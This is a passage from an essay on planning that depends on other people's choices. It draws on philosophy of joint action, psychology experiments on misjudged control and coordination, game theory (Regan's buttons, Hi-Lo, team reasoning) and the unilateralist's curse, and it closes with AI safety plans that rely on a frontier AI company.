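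Michael Bratman's solution is that I need to believe only that you will come if I intend to. That leaves my decision open, and once I decide to come, I can reasonably expect that you will too. P(*b* if *a*) in the planner's rule works the same way. It describes how others would respond to each action she might take, so she doesn't need to predict which one she will choose.

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains when a person can reasonably believe that if she keeps to a joint plan, the others will too. Suppose two friends plan to travel to Boston together, and each one's intention will last if and only if the other's does, perhaps because the trip is no fun alone, because each needs the other's help, or because they have made promises. Each can then be fairly confident that if she keeps to the plan, they will both go, and this gives her enough control to intend the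 joint trip. Each must also intend that the trip happen partly because the other intends it, which rules out taking a friend to Boston in the boot of a car.

Roth accepts that he has not refuted this. He complains that each traveller can see herself as settling the matter by intending the trip, but can't see the other as settling it in quite the same way.

Group size is the more serious limit for a planner. Bratman sets aside the complications of larger groups. In the minimum-effort experiments, stable pairs usually reached the best result and large groups never did, which suggests why those complications matter. A laboratory with one trusted partner may have good reason to think "if we file our failures, they will too". Thinking the same about nine other laboratories is much riskier, because it is wrong if any one of them holds back.

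Roth's proposal allows one person to settle what another will do. For example, I agree that you will choose where we eat on your birthday, and you choose an Indian restaurant. I don't then decide for myself whether to go there. I act on your decision much as I would act on an earlier decision of my own. Velleman had rejected the idea that one partner has authority over the other, since a boss who gives orders isn't sharing an activity. Roth answers that authority between partners is limited and mutual. I can drop your plan if I learn that the restaurant is closed or that you ignored what I can eat, and I may choose how we get there.

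Roth doesn't think consent explains every case in which one person can decide for a group, since people can start a game of chess without promising anything. But when members have agreed to let somebody decide, as they do when they join a society with a president and a rulebook, that person's "we will" can be a real decision. The president of the chemists' society can decide that it will open a register, although the staff might not manage it. The chemist at the conference can't decide what her audience will do with their failed experiments, because nobody there has agreed to let her.

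## How people misjudge their control over others

If asked, the chemist would say she can't decide what her audience does, but Wentworth claims that planners like her reason as if they could. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge their influence over events and each other, and have found that people overrate it in some situations and underrate it in others.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

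The best-known research concerns events that nobody controls. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds warrant. She predicted that people would become overconfident about a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as a choice to make or a nervous opponent.

In one of Langer's studies, people bought lottery tickets at work. Some chose their ticket and others were assigned one, and those who chose were about twice as likely to refuse to sell it back. In another study, people learned the three numbers on their ticket either one at a time over several days or all at once. Langer then offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who learned them all at once.

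If choosing a ticket makes it feel luckier, choosing a plan might make it feel more likely to work. But people in Langer's studies may have had other reasons for not wanting to sell tickets they had chosen. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that the tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked theirs more. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win.

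Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In a 1995 paper, Anton Kühberger and colleagues described four experiments that tried and failed to replicate Langer's finding and a similar one. The paper is quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. However, *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reported that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel both luckier and more likely to win.

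Klusowski and her colleagues ran the largest test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. They bet 21 cents on average, whether they picked the number themselves or had it assigned to them. In another experiment, when every number had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosers could pick a better number, the choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

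Choosers did seem overconfident in a few of the experiments. In one lottery with three identical boxes, people gave the box they had chosen a 36.5% chance of holding the prize, while people with an assigned box gave theirs 30.4%. The researchers suggest that a few people already thought some boxes were luckier. Suppose one person in five believes that the middle box has a 50% chance, and everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate for people's own boxes is 36.7%. If the boxes are assigned, only a third of the believers get the middle one, and the average is 33.3%, even though everyone's beliefs are the same in both cases. The data fit this account, since choosers gave their favourite box no higher a chance than people with assigned boxes gave their own favourite.

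So the illusion of control is weak support for Wentworth. Choosing a plan probably does little by itself to make a planner overconfident. But she may have been overconfident before she chose it, and unlike a lottery player, she has nobody to tell her the odds.

### Voters who expect company

A second line of research is closer to the planner's mistake because it involves other people's decisions. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome but can't cause it.

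In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some had heard that people who will live long tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others had heard that such people tolerate it worse. In the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they believed was linked to a long life. The shift let them feel like people who would live long, though it could not lengthen their lives.

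The second experiment applied the idea to voting. Each of 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about who decides elections. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a student's summary of the paper, describes an imaginary state in which each of two parties has 4 million supporters and another 4 million voters are independent. In one theory, supporters of both parties turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the result. In the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more of its own supporters to the polls wins.

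More students said they would vote in the second version, and more thought their vote would affect whether other supporters of their party voted. The researchers reckoned that one vote had equally little effect in both versions. But in the second, a student could think "if I vote, people like me will vote too", and those people would win the election.

The chemist could make the same mistake with the register. Suppose her field is either keen, so that 80% of laboratories would file their failed experiments, or reluctant, so that only 20% would, and she thinks these equally likely. She notices that her own laboratory, a typical one, is inclined to file. That is four times as likely in a keen field, so she should now be 80% sure that the field is keen, and the share of laboratories she expects to file rises from 50% to 68%. She is right to treat her own laboratory's inclination as evidence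 about the others.

But suppose she is still undecided, and files *in order to* raise the share from 50% to 68%. The other laboratories are no more willing than they were before. In the planner's rule, P(*b* if *a*) has to be the chance that others would act if she acted, but she has used the chance that they will act given the news that she did. Some decision theorists would defend her if the others reasoned almost exactly as she does, as copies of her would, but nine laboratory directors with different budgets are not that similar.

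This experiment comes closest to showing people treating a group's behaviour as something they can choose. Its main weakness is that the students never voted. The Wikisum summary calls the cold-water experiment far more persuasive, because people may not do what they say on a questionnaire. The second theory may also have appealed to loyalty, since a student who reads that her own party's turnout will decide the election may feel a stronger duty to vote, whatever she thinks about her effect on others.

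People also tend to expect what they want. In surveys about American elections, committed supporters of opposing candidates have regularly differed by 20 to 30 percent in their estimates of each candidate's chance of winning, although they could all read the same polls. Some of them may have preferred a candidate because he looked likely to win, and many probably knew mostly people who agreed with them. The second reason should worry planners, because they hear most often from people who came to their talks, and those people probably already agree with them.

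### Leaving other people out

A planner could also go wrong by never thinking about the others. In *Perspective neglect*, Williams, Lieberman and Amir (2021) tested this with tasks in which people do better by avoiding a crowd. In one experiment, 422 adults imagined a busy day with four free 15-minute slots for visiting the bank, at 9:00, 12:00, 2:30 and 4:45. Half first read a reminder to consider when and why other people would go to the bank.

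| Time chosen | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 51% | 34% |
| 12:00 | 12% | 7% |
| 2:30 | 31% | 56% |
| 4:45 | 7% | 4% |

A separate group of 101 people had ranked 2:30 as the least busy of the four times. So when asked, people could tell when the bank would be quiet, but most of those who chose without a reminder didn't use that knowledge.

A second version with 304 adults added a group reminded only of how busy the bank would be at different times. In that group 42% chose 2:30, compared with 36% of those who read no reminder and 55% of those who considered other customers' reasons. The difference between 42% and 55% could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether thinking about other customers' reasons helps more than thinking about how busy the bank will be.

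They also ran a test with real consequences, in which 100 business students applied for slots in a paid experiment that involved playing a video game. A lottery settled any slot that more than one student wanted. They calculated that the reminder raised a student's chance of getting a slot from 36% to 45%. The paper treats that difference as statistically beyond doubt, but it also gives each figure a standard error of about five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the bank results are better evidence.

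The reminder helps most when few people get it. If every customer had read it and chosen as the participants did, 2:30 would have become the busiest time at the bank. The chemist wants a crowd, while the bank customers wanted to avoid one, but she can also forget to consider other people's reasons. She knows from her own laboratory that writing up a failure takes three days, and that three days are hard to find. She could work out that nine other directors feel the same if she asked herself why they haven't already published their failures.

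Williams and colleagues found that people didn't need a reminder when everyone's motives were obvious. They also cite research in which imagining another person's point of view did little to improve predictions about that person, while asking the person directly worked better. So a planner who has remembered to consider the nine directors should call a few of them before she makes a forecast.

### The work of working together

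A planner may misjudge how much work a joint project takes even when everyone says they are willing to do it. In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) found that people increasingly underestimate the labour needed as teams grow. They note that managers may focus on the extra people and overlook the extra work of coordinating them.

In one experiment, teams built a human figure from 50 Lego pieces. *Small teams are quick & more productive* (2023), a short digest of the research, reports that pairs took 36 minutes and teams of four took 52. If those are elapsed times, the pairs used 72 minutes of labour and the teams of four used 208. But half an hour is a long time for two people to spend on 50 pieces, and the research is about labour, so the figures may be each team's minutes added together. In that case, the teams of four finished sooner, in 13 minutes instead of 18,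 but still used more labour.

People misjudge their control over others partly because the number of relationships in a group grows faster than the number of people. Two people have one relationship to maintain, four have six, and ten have 45. A planner who assumes that ten laboratories will take ten times the effort of one overlooks the 45 relationships between them.

An organisation has to divide a task and then put the parts back together. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argue in *Coordination neglect* that people overlook coordination because their everyday ideas about organising focus on the dividing. They describe two forms of this habit. In *partition focus*, people think hard about who will do what and little about how the pieces will fit. In *component focus*, they put money and effort into making one piece excellent, although its value depends on the others.

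Suppose the chemists' society gives the register to three committees, one to design the submission form, one to build the database and one to recruit laboratories. The form committee produces an excellent form with a free-text box for describing what went wrong, but the database committee has built a search that needs a fixed list of failure types. The recruiters have told laboratories that filing takes an afternoon. Although each committee has done its job, the society still has no working register because the committees' work doesn't fit together.

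Regular conversation between the committees would have caught this, but Heath and Staudenmayer argue that people talk too little when they try to combine their work. One cause is the "curse of knowledge", which makes it hard for people to imagine not knowing something they know, especially when they are specialists from different fields. The database committee never mentions the fixed list because its members think a searchable database obviously needs one.

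The paper draws on existing research and cases but does not measure how often organisations make these mistakes. Foss (2010), in *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, recommends it for its "useful illustrations and anecdotes". He complains that economics textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of organisation but give 95% of the space to motivation. If he is right, even specialists tend to assume that willing people will find a way to work together.

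These findings support a different criticism of group plans from Wentworth's. The manager who adds two people to a Lego team has authority over them but still underestimates the labour the task will take. A planner who carefully predicts everyone else's actions could make the same mistake. This optimism may still help explain why people write group plans, because a joint project looks like less work beforehand than it turns out to be.

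### Influence that people underrate

Other experiments have found the opposite error. In 2008 Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake reported that people who needed help underestimated, by as much as half, how likely others were to agree to a direct request. The requests were small, such as filling in a questionnaire or lending a phone. Flynn and Lake attributed the error to the person asking thinking about how much trouble the favour is, while the person being asked also thinks about how awkward it would be to say no.

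This error could lead the chemist to abandon her register. Only laboratories that file may read it, so hers benefits only if more than three others join. If she guesses that each of the nine directors has a 30% chance of agreeing, she expects 2.7 to join and gives up. If the true figure is 60%, she could have expected five or six to join, and her laboratory would have gained two or three days.

But lending a phone takes a minute, and the lender does it on the spot. A director who agrees over coffee to three days of work, because refusing would be awkward, can forget about it by Monday. Many people who signed the Free State Project's pledge to move to New Hampshire never moved. Someone who makes a large request should probably expect less help from this effect, and should count filed reports instead of promises.

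Flynn and Lake's result still gives reason to doubt the effect of the conference speech. An audience can applaud "we should publish our negative results" without awkwardness because the speaker has not asked anyone in particular to do it. The chemist may have overrated the effect of a general appeal and underrated that of nine separate conversations. These experiments did not compare the two, so this is a guess, but the chemist could test it in a week.

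In 2011 experiments, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore found that people overestimated their control when they had little of it, as Langer had claimed, but underestimated it when they had a lot. Uncertainty can explain both errors without a special illusion. People are unsure how much control they have, so their estimates drift towards the middle of the scale. People with no control can only overestimate it, and people with full control can only underestimate it. If, for example, every estimate fell halfway between the truth and 50%, a person with no control would claim 25% and a person with full control would claim 75%.

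This predicts that planners will overrate their influence most where they have least, such as over whole professions and distant governments, which fits Wentworth's complaint. But it also predicts that they will underrate what they can do in their own laboratory or with one trusted partner. Warning planners only about overconfidence would leave that second error uncorrected. Wentworth's advice to choose among one's own actions might correct both errors, provided that planners also look harder at how much those actions can do.

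### Testing the claim on real plans

The subjects of these experiments bet on dice, imagined elections, built Lego figures or asked strangers for favours. None of the experiments studied a person whose plan depended on a group over months or years.

To test the claim about strategic plans, a researcher could work with a foundation that receives a few hundred grant applications a year. Applicants have less reason to exaggerate once the funding decisions are final, so the researcher could then ask each successful applicant to list the plan's main steps, who has to take each one, and the chance that it will happen within two years. A small payment for accurate forecasts would encourage honesty. Two years later, the researcher would check which steps had happened.

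The comparison that matters is between the planners' own steps and everyone else's. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Average chance the planners gave | Steps that happened |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own steps | 80% | 55% |
| Other people's steps | 70% | 20% |

The planners overrated themselves by 25 percentage points and other people by 50, which would support Wentworth. If the second row had read 70% and 45%, the gap would be 25 points in both rows, and the planners would just be optimistic in general. The study needs the first row because people can also be too optimistic about their own work, as the late algorithms in Wentworth's own programme show.

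A researcher who collected only forecasts would miss the planners who never thought of the other people's steps as uncertain, because they will still give a probability when asked for one, much as the bank customers used what they knew once somebody reminded them. So before asking for any numbers, the researcher should ask an open question, such as what could stop the plan from working. If a planner needs ten firms to adopt a standard but doesn't list a firm saying no as an obstacle, the planner has probably made the mistake Wentworth describes.

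A second study could test his advice by telling half of a new group of applicants to choose only among their own actions and predict everyone else's, then letting them revise their plans before they start. Judges who didn't know which applicants had received this instruction would score each project's progress after two years. Projects differ so much that detecting a modest benefit would take several hundred of them. The researcher would also have to count the campaigns that applicants dropped because of the advice, since some might have succeeded.

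## When to plan as a group and when to plan alone

The advice to choose one's own actions and predict everyone else's might help a single grant applicant but do damage if a whole group followed it. The two industrialists who each refused to release their chemical were following this advice.

### Two people and two buttons

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) illustrates this objection with a small case. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Both want the best overall result, and neither can influence what the other does.

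| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If Poof isn't going to push, Whiff shouldn't push either, because not pushing gives 6 instead of 0. The same is true for Poof. So if neither pushes, each has made the best choice given what the other did, yet they get 4 less than if both had pushed. If both push, each has also made the best choice. The instruction "do what is best, given what the others do" fits both outcomes, so even people who follow it perfectly may get the worse one.

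Regan goes through several ways Whiff and Poof might escape. He accepts that in some sense both should obviously push. But this is obvious only if you consider what the pair could achieve, and the instruction doesn't require Whiff or Poof to do that.

Whiff could also treat the problem as a bet. If he thinks Poof is as likely to push as not, pushing is worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. More generally, if Poof has a chance *q* of pushing, pushing is worth 10*q* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 6/16, so pushing is the better bet when Poof's chance of pushing is above 37.5%. A planner who chooses her own action using a forecast of what her partner will do therefore need not get stuck.

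Regan objects that nothing in the story makes the odds even, and he shows that assuming even odds can backfire. Suppose the result is 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes. Whiff then expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They get 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

Forecasting that others probably won't act can also keep a group from acting. If Whiff and Poof each give the other a 30% chance of pushing, neither pushes, and each then concludes that he was right to doubt the other. Similarly, the chemist who has watched ten laboratories do nothing for years knows how they behave when they expect nobody to join them, but not how they would behave if they expected others to join.

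Regan's solution is that each person should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating. He breaks this down into five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort, whoever the other participants turn out to be.
2. Find out who else is ready and understands the situation.
3. Find out what everybody else is going to do.
4. Work out the best plan for the people who are ready, given what the others will do.
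5. Do your part of that plan.

If Poof is ready, both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is a group of one, whose best plan is not to push. The rule has people plan together when enough of them are willing and alone when nobody else is. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short blog post about the book, emphasises that the rule covers how people decide as well as what they do. Regan argued that it has to, because a theory that only tells people which button to push can't guarantee that its followers, however many there are, will do as well as they could together.

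The second step looks circular. Whiff has to find out whether Poof is ready to co-operate with people who are ready, which depends partly on whether Poof thinks Whiff is ready. Poof might be willing and still not push because he wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish. Regan replies that the two can co-operate without an endless chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs, as long as both understand the buttons, each knows the other is willing, and neither holds a false belief further along the chain.

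He says his main concern is theory, not practice. In practice, the second step is a forecast and can be as wrong as any other. The chemist has to estimate how many laboratories would file their failures if they heard that another laboratory was willing, rather than how many will file them if nothing changes.

### Asking what we should do

Economists including Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden have developed a similar idea, called team reasoning, as a theory of rational choice. A person who reasons this way works out which combination of actions would be best for the team, then does her own part. The planner who imagined ten firms adopting her standard seemed to do this, and it led her to the wrong campaign.

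Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, set out the premises that make such reasoning sound. The person must belong to the team. It must be common knowledge in the team that every member thinks of the team as acting together, that every member wants the same result, and that one combination of actions is the best way to get it. A member can then conclude "I should do my part". The mistaken planner knew which combination was best but not whether the ten firms saw themselves as a team.

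A game called Hi-Lo shows what team reasoning adds. Two players separately choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Almost anyone can see that they should choose high, but standard game theory doesn't imply it. In that theory, each player should make the best choice given what she expects the other to do, so a player who expects low should choose low. A player using team reasoning asks "what should we do?" and sees at once that both should choose high.

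People find the game easy. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 56 students played two versions, one where high paid ten times as much as low and one where it paid only a ninth more. In each version, 54 chose high. This doesn't show that they reasoned as a team, because a player who thought her partner was choosing at random would also choose high. If high pays 2 and low pays 1, she would expect to get 1 on average from high and 0.5 from low. In 2010 the same experimenters published two tests to separate team reasoning from a theory in which players respond to what a less thoughtful partner would pick. One test favoured team reasoning and the other favoured the rival theory. They concluded that the way people reason depends on the setting.

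The prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem for two people, is a harder test. In Gold and Sugden's version, both players get 3 if they co-operate and 2 if they don't. If only one co-operates, she gets 1 and the other gets 4. When strangers play such games once for money, typically 40% to 50% of them co-operate. Bacharach's explanation was that some people see the situation as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me", but ordinary generosity could explain the same figures.

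Bacharach also described a careful team reasoner, who allows for the chance that others aren't thinking as a team. In Regan's buttons example, suppose Whiff and Poof each have a chance *w* of thinking as a team, and that a person who doesn't think that way never pushes. If team reasoners push, the average result is 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)². If they don't, the result is always 6. Pushing is the better policy for team reasoners only when *w* is above 75%.

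That is twice the earlier threshold because the two are for different decisions. Whiff should use 37.5% to decide what to do if Poof's habits are already settled, and the pair should use 75% to decide which habit to have. If each has a 50% chance of being the sort of person who pushes, Whiff should push, because pushing gets an average of 5 and not pushing gets 3. But the pair would do better if neither were that sort of person, since they would always get 6 instead of an average of 4.

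Doing one's part in a good group plan can also cause harm when others don't join in. *What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon, 2025) discusses moral theories that judge an action by what would happen if everybody did it. These theories explain well why a person shouldn't litter. But although a world where nobody used violence would be peaceful, it doesn't follow that people should never defend themselves against violent attackers.

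Some philosophers reply that the theories should be based on what would happen if 90% of people took part. Salomon imagines a world in which charities would end poverty if 90% of comfortable people gave, but do more harm than good while they are short of money, so anyone who gives her share makes things worse. He concludes that "what if everyone did that?" is a fair objection to someone who makes an exception of himself, but not a general test of right and wrong. The chemist can put the question to a director who reads everyone else's failed experiments and never files his own, but she can't use it to show him that filing will be worth his time.

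Hayward argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that people who want to make the world better have two fundamental kinds of reason, individual reasons and team reasons, because many altruists each following individual reasons often do worse than they would by following team reasons. Even if he is right, a planner with both kinds of reason needs to know how many people are likely to act with her, because the best action can change with that number, as in Regan's buttons example.

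### Planning everybody's part

Once people have agreed on what the team should do, someone still has to work out the details. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) compares two ways that two people can plan to carry a table through a narrow doorway. In interconnected planning, each person plans their own movements, forms a view of the other's plan, and fits the two together. In parallel planning, each person makes a single plan for both people's movements and then does their share.

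A single plan can be simpler to make. If someone is organising a wedding and a workshop with many of the same guests, it makes sense to arrange transport once instead of making two plans and reconciling them.

Parallel planning needs no conversation as long as everyone arrives at the same plan. Two campers in a windy field can start putting up a tent without talking because one way of doing it stands out to both. The ten laboratories are unlikely to arrive at the same plan this way. Suppose there are just two sensible designs for a register, one with a fixed list of failure types and one with free text, and each director picks one at random. The chance that all ten pick the same design is 1 in 512.

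Butterfill also considers the objection that parallel planning is irrational, because a person who plans both people's movements seems to intend actions that somebody else will perform. He defends parallel planning only for bodily movement, not for deliberate planning. When a person watches someone else grasp a cup, her brain uses some of the same processes that would prepare her own grasp, without confusing whose hand is whose. Some experiments suggest that people who act together represent the whole action, not only their own parts. This evidence was recent when Butterfill wrote, and he drew only a provisional conclusion from it. It may help explain how people carry a table together, but it doesn't support planning years of other people's decisions.

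The chemist can still draw up a complete plan for the register, with a part for each laboratory, if she treats the other laboratories' parts as proposals. She should expect to have divided the work badly. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth retells a conversation about an imaginary company in which one team is building a big pile of rocks and another is testing widgets. The managers think the teams only need to consult each other about office space. A widget tester decides to get rid of all the company's rocks, and his manager agrees because this doesn't affect the office space. Wentworth argues that the problem determines where the work can be divided, and that a planner has to study the problem to find out where.

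### Announcements that come true

A public plan gives everyone the same version to work from. It can also change what people expect of each other, and in some groups that is enough to get the plan carried out. Suppose Whiff thinks Poof is 20% likely to push, so he doesn't push his own button. Poof then announces that he will push, and Whiff raises his estimate to 60%. Pushing is now worth 6 to Whiff and not pushing is worth 2.4, so he pushes. If the announcement had raised his estimate only to 30%, he still wouldn't have pushed.

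Pessimistic expectations can come true in the same way. Gold and Sugden point out that players who expect each other to choose high have good reason to choose high, and players who expect each other to choose low have good reason to choose low. A respected director who tells a meeting that nobody will ever use the register may be right partly because his prediction discourages people from using it.

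Regan shows that even an explicit agreement doesn't rule out the bad outcome. If Poof is going to break the agreement, Whiff should break it too. So the agreement helps only if it makes each of them more confident that the other will push. That depends partly on whether either would gain by lying. If Poof has secretly decided not to push, he wants Whiff not to push either, because 6 is better than 0. He then has no reason to claim that he will push, so Whiff can believe him if he says he will.

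In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise helps much less. A player who plans to hold back will still promise to co-operate, because she gets 4 if her partner co-operates and 2 if he doesn't. Even an honest promise wouldn't solve the problem, because a partner who is certain she will co-operate still gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by co-operating.

Some announcements work because the speaker could carry them out alone. In July 2012, investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly because they feared other investors would sell. Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September it set out a programme for buying the bonds of struggling governments. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell from more than 7% in July to a little over 5% at the end of the year. Other European measures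 probably helped. The bank never had to buy any bonds under the programme. Investors believed Draghi largely because the bank could create the money to buy them.

The chemist has that kind of power only over her own laboratory. If she tells the other directors "Here are the twelve failed experiments we filed this year", she is claiming less than if she says "We are all going to file our failures", but they have much more reason to believe her.

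### Relying on what others would do

Wentworth's advice allows for this, because the planner can count on anything other people would predictably do if she acted. His paper for complex systems theorists, for example, relies on readers who can't resist working on an interesting problem.

Similarly, he expects large organisations mostly to drift with the ideas around them. He thinks one person can push those ideas a little, for example by making it widely known that several lines of research are reaching the same answer.

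This answers part of Regan's objection, because Whiff can suggest to Poof beforehand that they both push, as either industrialist could have done. The objection still holds when people have to choose without contact, or when there are too many to approach. Whiff then has to estimate how likely the others are to think as a team, and he may not push if his estimate is too low.

Forecasts about other people often turn out wrong. To protect against surprises, Wentworth works on the obstacles that most of his possible plans share, which he calls "robust bottlenecks" in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*.

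Wentworth's example is someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid material instead of vacuum tubes. Nobody knew how to do this, and early attempts had failed. In that position, Wentworth would have learned to build prototypes quickly, looked for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them, and tracked down the cause of every odd result. That work would have been useful whichever design succeeded. He argues that a problem that blocks progress in most of the futures a planner has thought of will probably also block it in some that she hasn't.

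Wentworth already knew which discoveries had mattered when he used the amplifier example, so his own research is a better test. In 2022 he changed his mind about what an AI system should aim at, from human values to corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. His research on abstraction hardly changed, because he thought both aims depended on it. He also noted that two other researchers had come to similar problems from different directions. Their agreement is only modest support, because researchers in a small field read each other's work and may agree for that reason.

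In *Planning in the We-mode*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2017) describe a philosophical dispute that helps explain why the method is attractive. John Pollock argued that a planner can't score an action on its own, because it may be the first step of several plans and its value depends on which plan she goes on to follow. Paul Weirich replied that a proper score already includes what the action makes possible later. Work on a robust bottleneck should do well on either view, because it is a good first step in most of the plans.

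For example, suppose the chemist thinks there is a 30% chance that her society will open a register, a 20% chance that a journal will start printing failed experiments, a 10% chance that a university library will collect them, and a 40% chance that none of these will happen. A short standard form for describing a failed experiment would be worth 10 in any of the first three cases and 2 in the last, when only her laboratory would use it, so its score is 6.8. A detailed proposal for the society's register might be worth 15, but only if the society went ahead. Its score is 4.5, so she should write the form first.

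The method's weakness is that the planner chooses which futures to list. Three of the chemist's four futures involve somebody collecting written reports. If people in her field mostly learn about failures through gossip and shared students, her list will make the form seem more useful than it is.

### The risk of acting alone

A planner who doesn't wait for a group may do something the group was right not to do. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

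The curse can operate even if everyone is careful and means well. Suppose ten people could each perform a harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that somebody does it. Even if each person's chance of error were only 1%, the chance that somebody does it would be nearly 10%.

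The person who acts is usually the one with the most favourable estimate, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A planner who finds that she alone wants to act should treat this as evidence against her judgement. Suppose half of such acts are good, and she and two colleagues each judge them correctly nine times in ten. If she approves of an act and both colleagues independently disapprove, the chance that it is good is 10%.

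People can reduce this risk by sharing their information before anyone acts, lowering their own estimates to allow for the curse, or following a group rule such as a majority vote. Requiring even two of the ten to approve cuts the chance of the harmful act from 65% to 26%, and requiring three cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten have read the same misleading report, a vote will do little good.

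A rule that requires everyone's approval has the opposite fault. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The clearances in Oakland had this effect. How much agreement a planner should seek therefore depends on how much harm the act could do and whether anyone could undo it. It also depends on why the others object, since colleagues who would lose money or status if she acted are poorer judges of whether she should.

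A chemist doesn't need permission to publish an ordinary failed experiment, because the worst likely outcome is that nobody reads it. She should be more careful with a failed run that unexpectedly produced a poison, because other laboratories may have made the same substance and kept quiet for good reasons. Before she publishes that result, she should ask two or three people who would tell her if she was wrong.

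### One plan, step by step

Suppose the chemist writes in her editorial that the society should open a register and the laboratories should use it. She would count the plan as a success if six of the ten laboratories were filing reports within two years. To check the plan, she writes down who has to act at each step, why they would, and how much she can change the odds. The figures below are invented, and the chance given for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

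| Step | Who acts | Why they would | Chance if she does nothing | Chance if she does her part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The society votes for a register | Three board members | Members like the idea, and a vote takes little effort | 20% | 60% |
| The staff open it | The editor and the person who runs the database | It is part of their job, but they have no hours set aside for it | 50% | 70% |
| Six laboratories file reports | Six directors | Each saves time only if at least four others file | 5% | 10% |

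Her part is to bring the motion to the board, spend a week designing the register with the staff, and ask the directors to use it. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5% without her and about 4% with her. Most of the increase comes from her effect on the vote, which is also the step that would look most like success at the time. Even if the vote were certain, the plan would have only a 7% chance.

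The last step is the weakest. A report takes three days, so the first directors to join would lose time. Unless they accept that loss, the register can't grow one laboratory at a time. The chemist may have missed this because every director she spoke to said the register was a good idea.

She can reduce the three days herself. Suppose she designs a form that takes one day to fill in, and each shorter report saves a reader half a day instead of a full day. A director then breaks even when two others file, and gains a day and a half when five do. She should test the form on a colleague before relying on those numbers, because a report too short to be useful would save nobody any time.

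The form also lets her change the order of the steps. She could put her own reports on her laboratory's website and ask one director she knows well to add his, which would take him only half a day at first. She could then show the record to the other eight directors one at a time, and ask each to join if three others will. If the first director has an 80% chance of joining, and each of the eight has an even chance of filing in the end, she has a better than even chance of reaching six laboratories. She could do all this without the society's board or staff.

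She may be wrong about the eight directors, but she will find out within a few months, after a handful of conversations. Under the first plan, she might spend a year on the vote and the database before learning that nobody would file. A register on her own website might disappear if she changed jobs, so she would still want the society to take it over eventually. By then, she could show the board six laboratories already using it.

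## AI safety plans that rely on one company

People who worry about advanced AI can rarely leave the companies that build it out of their plans. Many of these plans rely on a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to notice a danger in one of its systems, decide to slow down or spend more on safety, and then carry out that decision. For example, a researcher might design a test for dangerous behaviour and expect "the lab" to stop if a model fails it. If each of the three steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is about 34%.

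Wentworth was scornful of plans that rely on one company, even though a company should be one of the easier groups to rely on, because its directors can make decisions and instruct staff. He said his plans did not depend on a big AI company magically becoming the best-run organisation of its size and building aligned AGI through "the magic of Friendship and Cooperation". He expected large organisations to drift with the ideas around them. If alignment researchers agreed on a good method, he thought there was a strong chance that the big companies would follow and do a lot of useful work. On this view, a company's own plan is a poor guide to what it will do.

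In 2022 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its approach to alignment, which was to use AI systems that were not yet fully aligned to help align stronger ones. Through a forum post by their colleague Rob, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares praised OpenAI for publishing it, although they disagreed with the approach. They challenged two other developers, Anthropic and DeepMind, to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan, even a secret one. He and Soares wanted written plans because a plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and see what has to change when new information arrives.

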